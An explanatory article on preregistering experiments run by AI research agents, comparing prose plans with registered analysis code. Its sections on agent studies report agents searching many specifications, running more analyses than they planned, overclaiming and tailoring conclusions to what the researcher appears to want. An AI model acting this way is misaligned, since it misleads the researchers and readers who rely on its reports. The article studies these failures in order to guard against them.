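# Executable analysis code versus prose plans as preregistration for automated experiments

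## Preregistration and automated experiments

A preregistration is a dated, unchangeable record of an experiment's hypotheses and planned analysis, made before the researchers know the results. Most preregistrations are prose plans, which describe the analysis in ordinary language. Someone must later turn that description into a program. In a code commitment, researchers register the runnable program itself, from raw data to reported result. Research agents are language-model systems that design, run, analyse or write up experiments with little human help. They can produce either kind of preregistration, so the difference has begun to matter in practice.

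### What a preregistration is for

The idea of preregistration is older than online registries. In a 1966 passage reproduced in *Preregistration and Transparency*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, the psychologist David Bakan worried about researchers who pick the version of a statistical test after seeing their data. He asked whether they should post themselves a letter, so that the postmark would prove what they had decided. Registries now use time-stamps for the same purpose. The definition in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* also requires researchers to put the plan where others can find it and to report every planned analysis afterwards. Without full reporting, researchers could plan ten analyses and publish only the best two.

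Medicine adopted registration before the social sciences. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of clinical trials, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries. Psychology and related fields followed after their replication crisis, when many published findings did not hold up as others repeated the experiments. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites the best-known figures, from a 2015 project in which 36% of the repetitions produced statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies.

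Registration seems to change what researchers report, though the evidence is correlational. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Before ClinicalTrials.gov required registration, 17 of 30 trials had significant results, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other aspects of these trials may have changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

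A preregistration lets readers tell confirmatory analysis from exploratory analysis. An analysis is confirmatory if the researchers settled it before seeing the data and exploratory if they settled it afterwards. Most studies contain both, and exploration is how people find things they were not looking for, but it is misleading to present an exploratory result as a confirmatory one. Suppose an agent looks through 200 test runs and notices that a new prompt helps on long questions. Those runs cannot then test that idea, because the idea came from a pattern in them. The agent needs new runs, or old ones it has not looked at.

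The labels "confirmatory" and "exploratory" blur the difference between choosing the hypothesis before seeing the data and choosing the analysis before seeing the data. As *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* points out, people often treat these as the same condition. But an agent can receive its hypothesis from a human before the experiment and still choose its rule for discarding outliers after seeing the results.

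### What a p-value assumes

Much of the case for preregistration depends on how p-values work. A researcher starts from a statistical model, which includes the hypothesis under test (usually the null hypothesis, that there is no effect), and measures how far the data lie from what the model predicts. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a distance at least that large if every assumption in the model were correct.

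Suppose an agent compares two training methods, finds a three-point difference in score and computes p = 0.03. If the methods were equally good and all the other assumptions held, a difference of three points or more would occur in 3% of such experiments. The most common mistake is to read this as a 3% chance that the methods are equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less.

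Fixing an analysis in advance is useful because it caps the false-positive rate, the share of experiments with no true effect in which the analysis reports one. For any cut-off α, the chance that p ≤ α when there is no effect is at most α. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out that when the analyst picks the analysis after looking at the data, the relevant quantity becomes the chance that p ≤ α *given that the analyst selected this analysis*, which can exceed α.

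Their example is an agent studying the effect of a minimum-wage rise on employment. It can test the effect on teenagers or on adults, and either test would be sound if chosen beforehand. Instead, the agent looks at both and reports the group with the larger response. It describes its test accurately and computes it correctly, but the p-value is still wrong. If the two tests were independent and the agent always reported the smaller p-value, it would report an effect in 9.75% of cases where neither group had one, nearly twice the nominal 5%. An agent can make this error without deliberately searching for a significant result, just by revising its analysis after looking at the data.

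One assumption behind a p-value, according to Greenland and colleagues, is that the researchers did not use intermediate results to choose which analyses to present. Similarly, one of the six principles in the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values is that "Proper inference requires full reporting and transparency" (Retraction Watch, 2016).

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid inference does not require preregistration, although advocates of preregistration have sometimes written as if it did. The paper's argument seems right. A p-value's validity depends on how the analyst chose the analysis, so a researcher who chose it blind to the results and told nobody still has a valid p-value. But readers have no way of knowing that the choice was blind. A preregistration gives them evidence about whether the researcher chose the analysis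 before seeing the results, and it is most useful where they have the least reason to take that on trust.

### P-hacking and its arithmetic

P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting one because its result is favourable. A famous case is Daryl Bem's 2011 paper on seeing the future. In one experiment, participants guessed which of two curtains would hide a picture, before the computer had chosen one. Bem had five categories of picture, which gave him five tests, and he based his result on the erotic pictures, where p was 0.013. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With five tests, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and Bem's p-value is above it.

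The general calculation is short. If there is no effect, one test at the 5% level comes out clean with probability 0.95. If k tests are independent, all of them come out clean with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k

That gives 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20.

Real analyses of one dataset are rarely independent, and tests that tend to agree inflate the false-positive rate less. If all ten tests always gave the same answer, the rate would stay at 5%. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated a researcher who measures several outcomes with no true effect and stops at the first significant one. With ten uncorrelated outcomes, the false-positive rate reached roughly 40%, as the formula predicts, and it fell as the correlation between outcomes rose. Larger samples did not reduce it. However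 the tests depend on each other, the rate cannot exceed the number of tests times the error rate of each, which is 50% for ten tests at 5% (*Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, 2024).

P-hacking is possible even with a single test of one outcome, which was the case that worried Bakan. A two-sided test counts an effect in either direction. A one-sided test counts only one direction, so it halves the p-value if the observed effect is in that direction. A researcher who gets p = 0.08 and then decides that a one-sided test was appropriate can report 0.04. Someone who does this whenever the two-sided p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10 has a false-positive rate of 10%.

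Small decisions like this one multiply the number of possible analyses. An open choice is an analysis decision that the plan does not settle, and a specification is one complete set of decisions. *Preregistration*, a chapter of a textbook on experimental methods, gives an example in which five open choices with five defensible options each produce 5^5 = 3,125 specifications. Most of these would give results that agree, so nobody should put k = 3,125 into the formula. But a Bonferroni correction has to cover every analysis the researcher might have reported, and a researcher who makes the choices during the analysis does not know how many that is.

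Researchers disagree about how much damage p-hacking by humans has done. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) text-mined the published literature and found that p-hacking was widespread, but that its effect seemed weak relative to the real effects that scientists were measuring. The effect may be weak only because p-hacking is tedious for humans. When Stefan and Schönbrodt chose a plausible range for its severity, they assumed that researchers do not automate the search, for instance by looping through covariates with a script, but research agents routinely write such scripts.

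### Experiments run by research agents

A research agent is a language model connected to a computer. It reads files, writes and runs a program, reads the output, and decides what to try next. It repeats these steps until it has something to report.

A current example is Athanor, a system for research on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a small raw model, public data, no research advice, and a node of eight graphics processors each. Over 104 hours, and for about $12,000, the agents ran 500 jobs and requested 255 full evaluations. They raised the model's average score on six development tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the vendor's own post-trained version.

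Picking the best of 255 scores selects partly for luck. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues used a second set of tasks that the agents did not know existed, and scored it after the campaign. On those tasks the model went from 9.2 to 48.2, against 47.9 for the vendor's version, so most of the gain was real. The narrow lead over the vendor is less certain. Under the evaluation settings that the agents worked with, the vendor's model was slightly ahead on the development tasks, 66.4 to 66.1. The order reversed when the team measured again with a longer output limit and the same sampling setting for every model. There may be good reasons for the later settings, but the reversal shows that the result of such a close comparison can depend on how the models are measured.

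Athanor's agents had a fixed score to improve, as did the agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The latter devised training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

Agents have done worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked that paper's authors to review the result. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without engineering help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. One wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Such choices can undermine a study even when nobody intends to mislead. Kirgis and colleagues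 found no sign in the logs of agents hiding or misrepresenting experiments, and if anything the agents were quick to drop attractive claims in favour of negative ones.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an agent choose its own question, commit its plans to version control before running the experiments that used them, and supply one entry point that regenerates every reported number. An agent from another developer then reran the study and checked that the plans came before the results. Fujimura also preregistered four runs of the system. After seeing three of the results, he amended the preregistration to count a pilot run as well. He discloses the amendment as a deviation, meaning a difference between the registered analysis and the reported one.

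All of these experiments are run *by* agents. A separate literature covers experiments *on* agents, in which language models stand in as the participants and researchers study how they play economic games or answer moral dilemmas. Vaccaro writes about that literature, where a human typically chooses the analysis. The categories can overlap. One of the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues set was about the personas of language models, so an agent was experimenting on models. The distinction that matters here is who or what makes the analysis decisions.

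### What changes when an agent does the work

Trying forty specifications takes a human analyst days of dull work, and that tedium has always been a modest safeguard against searching for a favorable result. An agent can run them all with a short script. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents asked for a compelling finding often report significant results on data that contain no effect.

An agent can often also generate new data at any time, by calling a model again or launching another training run. This is an advantage, since the best response to a doubtful result is a fresh experiment. But it also allows p-hacking by repeating the whole experiment until the result is significant, which is rarely practical with human participants. Fresh samples are independent, so the chance of at least one false positive in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, with no reduction for correlation between tests.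 If there is no true effect, it takes 20 attempts on average to get a significant result.

In 2023, Horton and colleagues argued that when an experiment on a language model costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can keep trying until something works and leave the earlier attempts out of the paper.

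The reply is stronger, though Horton and colleagues have a point about one kind of error. If experiments are cheap for the agent to run, they are cheap for a sceptic too, and a single rerun will usually expose a lucky sample. But it will not expose a prompt or scoring rule that the agent picked from dozens because it gave the wanted answer, since the same choice will give that answer again. Vaccaro shows how much such choices can change a result. Across 2,430 specifications of one experiment on anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary starting number on a later estimate), the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

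Some automated experiments are expensive, slow or impossible to repeat. Athanor's budget works out at about $24 a job, and some of its hypotheses took hours of computing to test. An agent analysing historical employment figures cannot generate more historical data. In such cases, it is tempting to reanalyse the existing data rather than rerun the experiment.

The remaining difference is the effort of writing the plan. For many human researchers, a finished analysis program is much more work than a page describing one, which is a fair reason to register the page. An agent writes code as easily as prose, and it has to write the program anyway to produce a result, so it could register the program at the start. Does committing code close the gap that a prose plan leaves between what the researchers registered and what they finally ran? And which decisions does the commitment not cover, even when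 every line of the analysis is frozen?

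## What a prose plan leaves open

Suppose a research agent registers this plan before testing a new way of training a language model: "We will compare training method A with baseline B over several random seeds, excluding failed runs, and test the difference at the 5% level." A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Researchers use several seeds because a single run can turn out well or badly by luck.

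The plan looks reasonable, and a reviewer might well approve it. But the agent still has to turn it into a program, and many different programs fit the wording.

### Sixty-four programs from one sentence

At least six choices remain open, and the table gives two defensible options for each. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. A run diverges when the model's error grows and never recovers.

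| Open choice | One program | Another program |
|---|---|---|
| Number of seeds | 5 | 10 |
| What counts as a failed run | Runs that crashed | Runs that crashed or diverged |
| Checkpoint | The last one | The best one |
| Metric | Share of all test questions answered correctly | Average of the shares for each subject |
| Pairing | Compare A with B seed by seed | Compare all A runs with all B runs |
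| Direction of the test | Two-sided | One-sided |

If a prose plan leaves six choices open, with two options each, 64 different programs fit it. An agent could run all of them, report the most favourable result and truthfully claim to have followed the plan. If the 64 tests were independent, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 96%. The programs mostly share the same training runs, so the real figure would be much lower. It would still exceed 5%, and a reader could not tell by how much.

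Some of these choices, such as the definition of failure, can reverse a result. Suppose that nine of ten runs with method A score 66, the tenth diverges and scores 20, and all ten runs with B score 64. If divergence counts as failure, the tenth run is excluded and A leads by 2 points. If only crashes count, that run stays in, A's average drops to 61.4, and A trails by 2.6.

The choice between a paired and an unpaired test can matter just as much. Suppose B scores 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68 on five seeds, and A scores 61.5, 63, 66, 67 and 70 on the same seeds. A scores higher on every seed, by 1.5 points on average. A paired t-test uses only the five differences, which range from 1 to 2 points, and gives p ≈ 0.003. An unpaired test compares the 1.5-point lead with the standard deviation across seeds, which is about 3 points, and gives p ≈ 0.49. Pairing is appropriate if A and B start from the same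 weights and see the data in the same order under each seed, but the agent's plan doesn't specify whether they do.

The word "several" also leaves the number of seeds open. An agent can run five seeds, look at the p-value, and run five more if it is above 0.05, and either total would fit the plan. For normally distributed scores with a known spread, testing twice in this way raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%, and further tests raise it more.

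Sixty-four is a low count, because there are more than two kinds of test and more than two ways to choose a checkpoint. If a language model also generates or labels the data, the researcher can tune its prompts, its decoding parameters (which control how the model picks its words) and its output format (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*). Two options for each of these would turn 64 programs into 512.

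The agent could write a better plan in prose: "Train both methods with seeds 1 to 10. A run has failed only if it crashed. Score the last checkpoint by the share of all test questions answered correctly. Compare the methods with a two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level." This settles all six choices but raises another. If A crashes on seed 4, should the agent drop B's run on seed 4 too, rerun A, or replace the seed for both methods? Another sentence could settle this, but a writer who doesn't think of the question will still have a plan that reads as complete. A program has to do something with the unmatched run, even if it only stops with an error.

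### How specific human plans are

*Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 choices that a plan ought to settle, partly as a checklist for judging preregistrations. The choices range from formulating the hypothesis to reporting the results, so a plan can settle every statistical detail and still leave many choices open.

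*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compared how much real plans settle in two formats on the OSF, an online registry, using a random sample of 53 preregistrations from each. The "standard" format gave researchers very little guidance. The structured format had detailed instructions, and an independent reviewer checked that each plan was complete.

The structured plans left less room for opportunistic choices, with a Cliff's delta of 0.49. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.49 means that a random structured plan would be more restrictive than a random plan from the other group about three times in four.

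Neither format removed every open choice. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the instructions and the review, and because it used existing preregistrations, the people who used the structured format may have been more careful to begin with. Still, it makes sense that direct questions draw out more detail than a blank page. *Preregistration in diverse contexts*, which proposes a template for research with cognitive models, points out that templates differ in how detailed their questions are. Long templates should be less of a burden for agents than for people.

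A specific plan helps only if researchers follow it or disclose where they did not. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked every article published with a Preregistered badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Of the 27 preregistered studies in those articles, only two had no deviations from the plan. One disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none.

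Claesen and colleagues note that following the plan is not always feasible or even desirable. Deviations do harm when the article does not disclose them, because most readers will not compare it with the plan line by line. The preregistrations they studied were also early ones, and practice may have improved since.

Judging a study by its number of deviations makes vaguer plans look better, because a deviation is visible only where the plan was specific enough to contradict. An agent that registers the sentence about methods A and B can pick any of the 64 programs without deviating, but one that registers the more careful version deviates as soon as it scores a different checkpoint.

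Preregistration of this kind has not clearly changed what psychologists find. In *Preregistration in practice* (2023), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration prize or badge with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. This contrasts with the sharp fall in significant results that Kaplan and Irvin saw in cardiovascular trials.

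Loose plans could explain the null result, because a plan that permits 64 analyses does little to prevent p-hacking. Other possible explanations are that researchers preregister the hypotheses they are most confident about, or that the comparison studies contained little p-hacking. The study can't separate these explanations because researchers chose for themselves whether to preregister.

### Rebuilding a program from its description

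A more direct way to measure the gap is to test whether someone can rebuild the program from a description of the analysis. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* with two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5. They used Brady and Finnigan's 2014 study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy.

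The agents had to reproduce 72 published coefficients under five conditions, with ten runs of each agent per condition. In the first condition, they had only the data and the research question. The next three added, in turn, the text of the methods, the published results and the original code. The fifth gave them the complete replication package and web access. An exact match required the correct significance marker, plus an odds ratio (the measure of effect) and a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) that were both correct to three decimals.

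Without the code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients on average in every condition. Codex matched 1.1% when it had only the methods and 39.4% when it also had the published results, so it usually failed to find an analysis that produced those results even when it could see them. With the code, both agents reproduced everything except one significance marker, which the original article had misprinted.

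Alizadeh and colleagues traced the misses they inspected mainly to four decisions about the data that appear in neither the article nor its supplement:

- The 1996 survey recorded "no answer" to the household-income question as 999,996. The analyst has to decide what to do with those entries.
- The data did not settle whether people outside the labour force counted as self-employed, so the original analysts had filled in a value.
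- The 1996 and 2006 surveys coded education differently, and the analyst has to fit both schemes into three categories.
- The model contains an indicator for every country but one, and the analyst has to choose which country to leave out.

The original program specifies all four decisions. Without it, the choices varied between runs, and the number of respondents in an analysis shifted by up to about 1,000. None of these decisions looks important enough to mention in a plan, and few people would think to ask about them.

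The test was in some ways easier than working from the article alone, because the agents' instructions included details that the article lacks, such as which survey column held each variable and how to align the country codes. The instructions also seem to have covered the education categories, although the paper lists them among the missing information, so it is unclear how much the choice of categories contributed to the misses.

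A preregistration would probably do worse than this methods section, because Brady and Finnigan described an analysis they had already carried out, while a preregistration describes a program that may not exist yet, for data nobody has seen. Writing the program in advance leaves no choice open, but some choices may be wrong. If the programmer has never heard of the 999,996 code, the program will treat those respondents as having incomes of almost a million.

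The agents reproduced the broad conclusions much more often than the exact numbers. When Alizadeh and colleagues required only the sign and significance marker to match the original, working from the methods alone, Claude Code matched 68.6% of coefficients and Codex 77.8%. Both exceeded 91% in better-documented conditions. That may be enough for a reader who wants to know whether the study's main finding holds up.

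It is less reassuring for a preregistration. The exact digits matter most when a result is close to the cut-off, since a slightly different sample can move p from 0.06 to 0.04. An agent that can choose between several readings of its plan after seeing the results needs only one of them to put p below the cut-off.

### How agents fill the gaps

In the reproduction test, the agents were trying to match a known answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) studied what agents do when they have a hypothesis to test and choose most of the analysis themselves. Their study built on an experiment in which 29 human teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

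Bertran and colleagues used that dataset and two others. One came from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the other from long-running American election surveys, which the agents used to study television news and political views. For each dataset, the researchers fixed the hypothesis and the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. In the referee data, the estimand was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. The agents chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for, which model to fit and how to compute the uncertainty. They had roughly as much freedom as they would under a prose plan with a precise question but little detail about method.

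Four language models produced 4,946 analyses. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each and rejected those with clear faults, such as invented results or the wrong estimand. Even among the 3,303 that passed, agents reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis. On the election data, the estimates ranged from negative to positive.

Some of this variation was deliberate. Bertran and colleagues set the models' sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, high enough to encourage different approaches. An agent run at a lower temperature might vary less from run to run. But the runs would then agree because of the model's default choices, and someone else's agent might have different defaults. The choice of model shifted the results, especially on the referee and programming data.

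The agents' conclusions also depended on their instructions. Bertran and colleagues gave the agents five personas, ranging from a sceptic who suspected the hypothesis was false to an analyst told to maximise the evidence for it by any means. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the second of these personas than with the sceptic on the election data, and 66 points higher on the programming data.

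Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, while telling it to look for support caused large shifts. Agents told to look for support searched through specifications much more often and also overclaimed more, so open choices in the analysis account for only part of the effect. The auditor rejected 57% of analyses from the most extreme persona, compared with 23% under neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them.

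Someone using an agent for honest research is unlikely to order it to find support by any means, but they might keep asking whether there is a better way to look at the data. In a working paper on whether Claude Code and Codex p-hack, which Bertran and colleagues cite, Samuel Asher and colleagues found that language models can adjust their conclusions to suit what the researcher appears to want.

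Alizadeh and colleagues had a more encouraging result on immigration and social policy. In a separate experiment, they gave each agent the hypothesis and the data and let it design its own analysis, 20 times over. They compared the resulting specifications with those of 20 human teams on 174 decisions. Among roughly 857,000 pairs of an agent's specification and a human's, or of one from each agent, no two were identical. Yet most of the estimates in every group were statistically indistinguishable from zero. An open choice is harmful only if the options lead to different answers, and on this question they mostly did not. (The same paper describes a prompt that changed an agent's verdicts while its estimates hardly moved, which is a problem with the step after the analysis.)

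The researchers usually can't know in advance whether their question is one of the robust ones. They can find out afterwards by running many specifications and reporting the whole range of results, as Bertran and colleagues recommend for any analysis by an AI system. For the plan about methods A and B, they would report all 64 results.

Bertran and colleagues also provide the best evidence that prose can be enough. They gave agents the written specification of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they thought it justified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, and the details the team had left out did not alter the conclusion. This was one specification of one dataset, and the paper does not report what happens when an agent with the same specification is also told to find support. But the result suggests that a careful description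 can leave very little room for different results, at least if the conclusion is not sensitive to the details.

### Whether agents keep to their plans

Agents write fuller plans than people do. Before each analysis of the immigration data, Alizadeh and colleagues had the agents write a research design, then compared these designs with the ones the human teams had registered. They counted the specifications each plan implied by multiplying the number of outcomes by the number of ways of measuring immigration. The human plans implied 9.8 specifications on average, compared with 20.3 for Claude Code's plans and 18.6 for Codex's.

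Claude Code then ran an average of 52.9 specifications, about 2.6 times as many as it had planned, and exceeded its planned number in all 20 runs. The human teams ran about 1.8 times as many as they had planned. Codex averaged 17.9, almost exactly what it had planned, but its individual runs ranged from 2 to 58. Three of them stopped after two specifications, even though every Codex plan implied at least 14.

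The 2.6 figure probably overstates how far Claude Code departed from its plans. The count covers only outcomes and measures of immigration, but the plans contained other checks. 90% of Claude Code's plans mentioned repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time, which could add many specifications without departing from the plan. Extra checks are good practice if the agent reports them all and has named one analysis as the main one. If it hasn't, a long plan may be worse than a short one, because it gives the agent more results to choose from.

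The ambiguity in this count is a weakness of prose plans. Alizadeh and colleagues had both the plans and the programs, but it is still hard to tell from their figures whether the agent did what it had registered. *ReplicatorBench*, a set of tests for agents that repeat published research, has the same problem.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already repeated with new data. The new results met the criteria for a successful replication in 20 cases and did not in the other 19. The agent must register a plan before it runs anything. The plan is a written form with 30 graded fields covering the hypothesis, the data, the method, the code base, the software environment and the steps of the analysis. The agent can keep editing its program after registration, and the test set-up encourages this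 whenever the program crashes.

A language model then grades each field against the human team's preregistration. The plans of the four models scored between 69 and 84 out of 100 with GPT-4o as the judge, and between 43 and 54 with GPT-5. Three human evaluators who graded a sample of the agents' work from several stages agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Deciding whether two descriptions of an analysis match takes judgement, but a reviewer can compare two programs by running both on the same data and checking the output.

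Nguyen and colleagues do not separately score whether agents followed their plans. The agent itself reports how closely its work matched the plan, and the judge grades that report as part of a broader score for interpreting the results. The researchers mention deviations from the plan as one reason agents reached wrong conclusions, but they do not count them. The best agent, based on GPT-5, agreed with the human team on the outcome in 77% of cases.

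One of their examples shows how an analysis can drift unintentionally. An agent was translating a program from the statistical language R into Python, and its first version crashed because it never loaded the data. The agent fixed this by loading a file called "data_clean", although the original program used "data_clean_5pct". Both files existed, so the new version ran without an error but gave the wrong result. A plan to "fit the model to the cleaned data" would be consistent with either file.

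A more detailed plan did not guarantee a better result. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld the human team's code, the GPT-5 agent explored the data more and wrote plans that scored higher. But it then had to write its own analysis, and its conclusions agreed with the human team's less often.

The models in this benchmark date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes such as loading the wrong file. But better models will not solve the whole problem. The agents in the immigration study were much newer and still could not recover decisions that nobody had written down. A more capable agent may choose a more sensible reading of "failed runs", but it cannot recover the author's intended reading if the author never chose one.

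### What prose does better

A program records what to compute but not why. The code for a paired t-test is the same whether the researchers predicted that A would win, predicted that B would, or had no prediction. It does not explain why A should help or which result would count against that explanation. Readers need this information to judge whether the experiment tests anything interesting, and prose is the natural place for it. Prose also lets people who do not read code examine the plan. For example, a biologist might notice from a written description that an exclusion rule would throw out the most important patients.

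*Preregistration in diverse contexts* notes that writing a plan can help researchers organise and streamline their work, as well as limit bias. An agent that has to explain why it is excluding failed runs may discover that it has no good reason to exclude them.

Reasons are also useful when something unexpected happens. Suppose the plan about methods A and B had included the words "excluding failed runs, because hardware faults are unrelated to the training method", and a run with method A then diverged. The plan still doesn't define failure, but the reason shows that the run should stay in, because the divergence may well be related to the method. A program that drops every run with a score below 30 would have excluded it, and a reader who had only the program could not tell whether its author intended that.

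An agent can register both code and a prose plan, where the code fixes the computation and the prose gives the hypothesis and the reasons. It should also state which takes precedence in case they conflict.

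## Writing the analysis plan as a program

Peikert, van Lissa and Brandmaier (2021), in *Reproducible Research in R*, describe Preregistration as Code, a way to register code and prose together. Researchers draft their paper before the experiment and register the draft. The introduction and methods are ordinary text, but a program inside the document generates every number, table and figure in the results section. Until the real data arrive, the program runs on simulated data with a known true effect.

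### Three functions and a draft paper

For each hypothesis, Peikert and colleagues recommend writing three functions, which are named blocks of code that take an input and return an output:

1. `simulate_data()` produces a dataset with the structure the researchers expect. They write it first, because it is hard to write an analysis for data whose shape they have not pinned down.
2. `planned_analysis()` takes a dataset and returns every result the paper needs. The researchers revise the first two functions until the analysis runs without an error and recovers the effect they put into the simulated data.
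3. `report_analysis()` takes those results and returns the finished text, tables and figures.

Chaining the functions as `report_analysis(planned_analysis(simulate_data()))` prints a complete results section for an experiment that has not happened yet. The tutorial's example tests whether men and women differ in Machiavellianism, a personality trait. Its document checks for a data file and, if there isn't one, simulates the data and prints a warning in red. Once the file exists, the same command fills the results section with real numbers, and the researchers only have to write the discussion.

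The reporting function specifies what goes into the results table, which prose plans often leave open. If an agent registers a function that prints all ten outcomes, it cannot drop eight of them later without changing the code. Similarly, analysis plans for clinical trials usually contain empty "shells" of the tables and graphics that the final report will include. *Preregistration and Transparency* reprints David Bakan's advice to his students in the 1960s, which was to lay out their tables before collecting any data and fill them with made-up numbers.

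### What running the program exposes

Peikert and colleagues argue for code mainly because researchers can test whether the plan is complete by running it, since a program with a missing step often stops with an error. Some plans describe impossible analyses, such as fitting a statistical model with more unknown quantities than the data can determine. Such a model sounds reasonable in prose, and many researchers would discover the problem only when they tried to fit it to their real data and had to depart from the plan.

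Running the program does not expose every gap, because software fills many of them with default settings. Peikert and colleagues give the example of the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test, which compares two groups by the ranks of their values. An R programmer can call `wilcox.test`, or convert the values to ranks and call `t.test`. Peikert and colleagues consider both valid. But the first assumes equal variances, while the second allows for unequal variances because R's `t.test` applies Welch's correction by default. The two programs can therefore give different p-values, and a prose plan that names only the test is consistent with both.

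Registering either program fixes the choice, even if its author didn't know there was a choice to make. This prevents p-hacking, since nobody can switch to the other version after seeing the results, but the default may still be a poor choice for the data. An agent should therefore write out the settings that matter, even where they match the default, so that a reviewer can see and question them. In a worked example in *Preregistration and Transparency*, for instance, the registered command includes the setting for unequal variances, and the text gives the version numbers of R and of the package that runs the test.

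### Decisions that depend on the data

Researchers sometimes resist detailed plans because the right analysis depends on how the data turn out. Code can handle this with if-else branches, which run one block if a condition holds and another if it does not. Peikert and colleagues suggest a branch that switches to more robust methods when the data violate an assumption about their distribution. A program can also contain a whole exploratory procedure, such as an algorithm that selects among hundreds of predictors. Describing such a procedure fully in words is hardly feasible, but the code records exactly how much searching the procedure does.

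Branches can also determine how the experiment itself is run. In Vaccaro's example, researchers first run a small pilot. If the model answers fewer than 20% of the questions correctly, they lengthen the context by 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If it answers more than 90% correctly, they switch to harder questions from a backup set. They must write down both thresholds and both changes before the pilot.

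A fully specified branch can still be statistically unsound. An agent could register the rule "run five seeds, and run five more if p is above 0.05". The code would be unambiguous, but the second test would inflate the false-positive rate just as much as an unannounced one. Even a sensible branch can shift the error rate, because the final p-value isn't adjusted for the choice that led to it. The author has to check the whole procedure, including the branches.

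Some decisions do not fit into code. Peikert and colleagues give the example of visual inspection, where a researcher looks at a plot and judges whether something is wrong. They recommend describing such steps in words or treating them as deviations. Often a numerical rule can replace the judgement. For example, an agent can define instability as an error above a stated level for a stated number of steps, instead of looking at training curves for runs that seem unstable. If no rule captures the judgement, a person can classify the curves without knowing which method produced them, and the program can read those classifications from a file. A model that reads images could also classify the curves, but then the commitment must also specify that model and its prompt.

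### Programs that return a verdict

Even if the program specifies how to compute every estimate, someone still has to decide whether the estimates support the hypothesis. *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigour by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine Readable* (Lakens and DeBruine, 2020) proposes putting the rule for this decision into the program as well. Researchers specify which results matter, what values to compare them with and how to combine the comparisons. The software then returns "corroborate", "falsify" or "inconclusive".

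Their example is an experiment that DeBruine published in 2002. Twenty-four people played a game about trusting a partner with money. They saw a photograph of each partner, blended with either the player's own face or a stranger's. Players trusted partners more often when the face resembled their own, but did not repay their trust more often. DeBruine concluded that resemblance can increase prosocial behaviour. Lakens and DeBruine point out that the 2002 article never specified whether an effect on one of the two measures would be enough.

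The machine-readable version uses a confidence interval for each of the two measures. This interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a chosen level. The program also needs a smallest effect size of interest, which Lakens and DeBruine set at a difference of 0.2 moves per player. It returns "corroborate" if, for at least one measure, the interval lies entirely above zero and extends above 0.2. It returns "falsify" if both intervals lie entirely below 0.2. Any other result is inconclusive. Because either measure can corroborate the hypothesis, the intervals are 97.5% instead of the usual 95%.

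The interval for trust ran from 0.02 to 0.98, so the verdict was "corroborate". The interval for repaying trust ran from −0.51 to 0.43. The result for that measure alone would be inconclusive, because the interval includes effects twice as large as the smallest effect of interest. A researcher who looked only at the p-value of 0.83 might instead conclude that resemblance has no effect on repayment.

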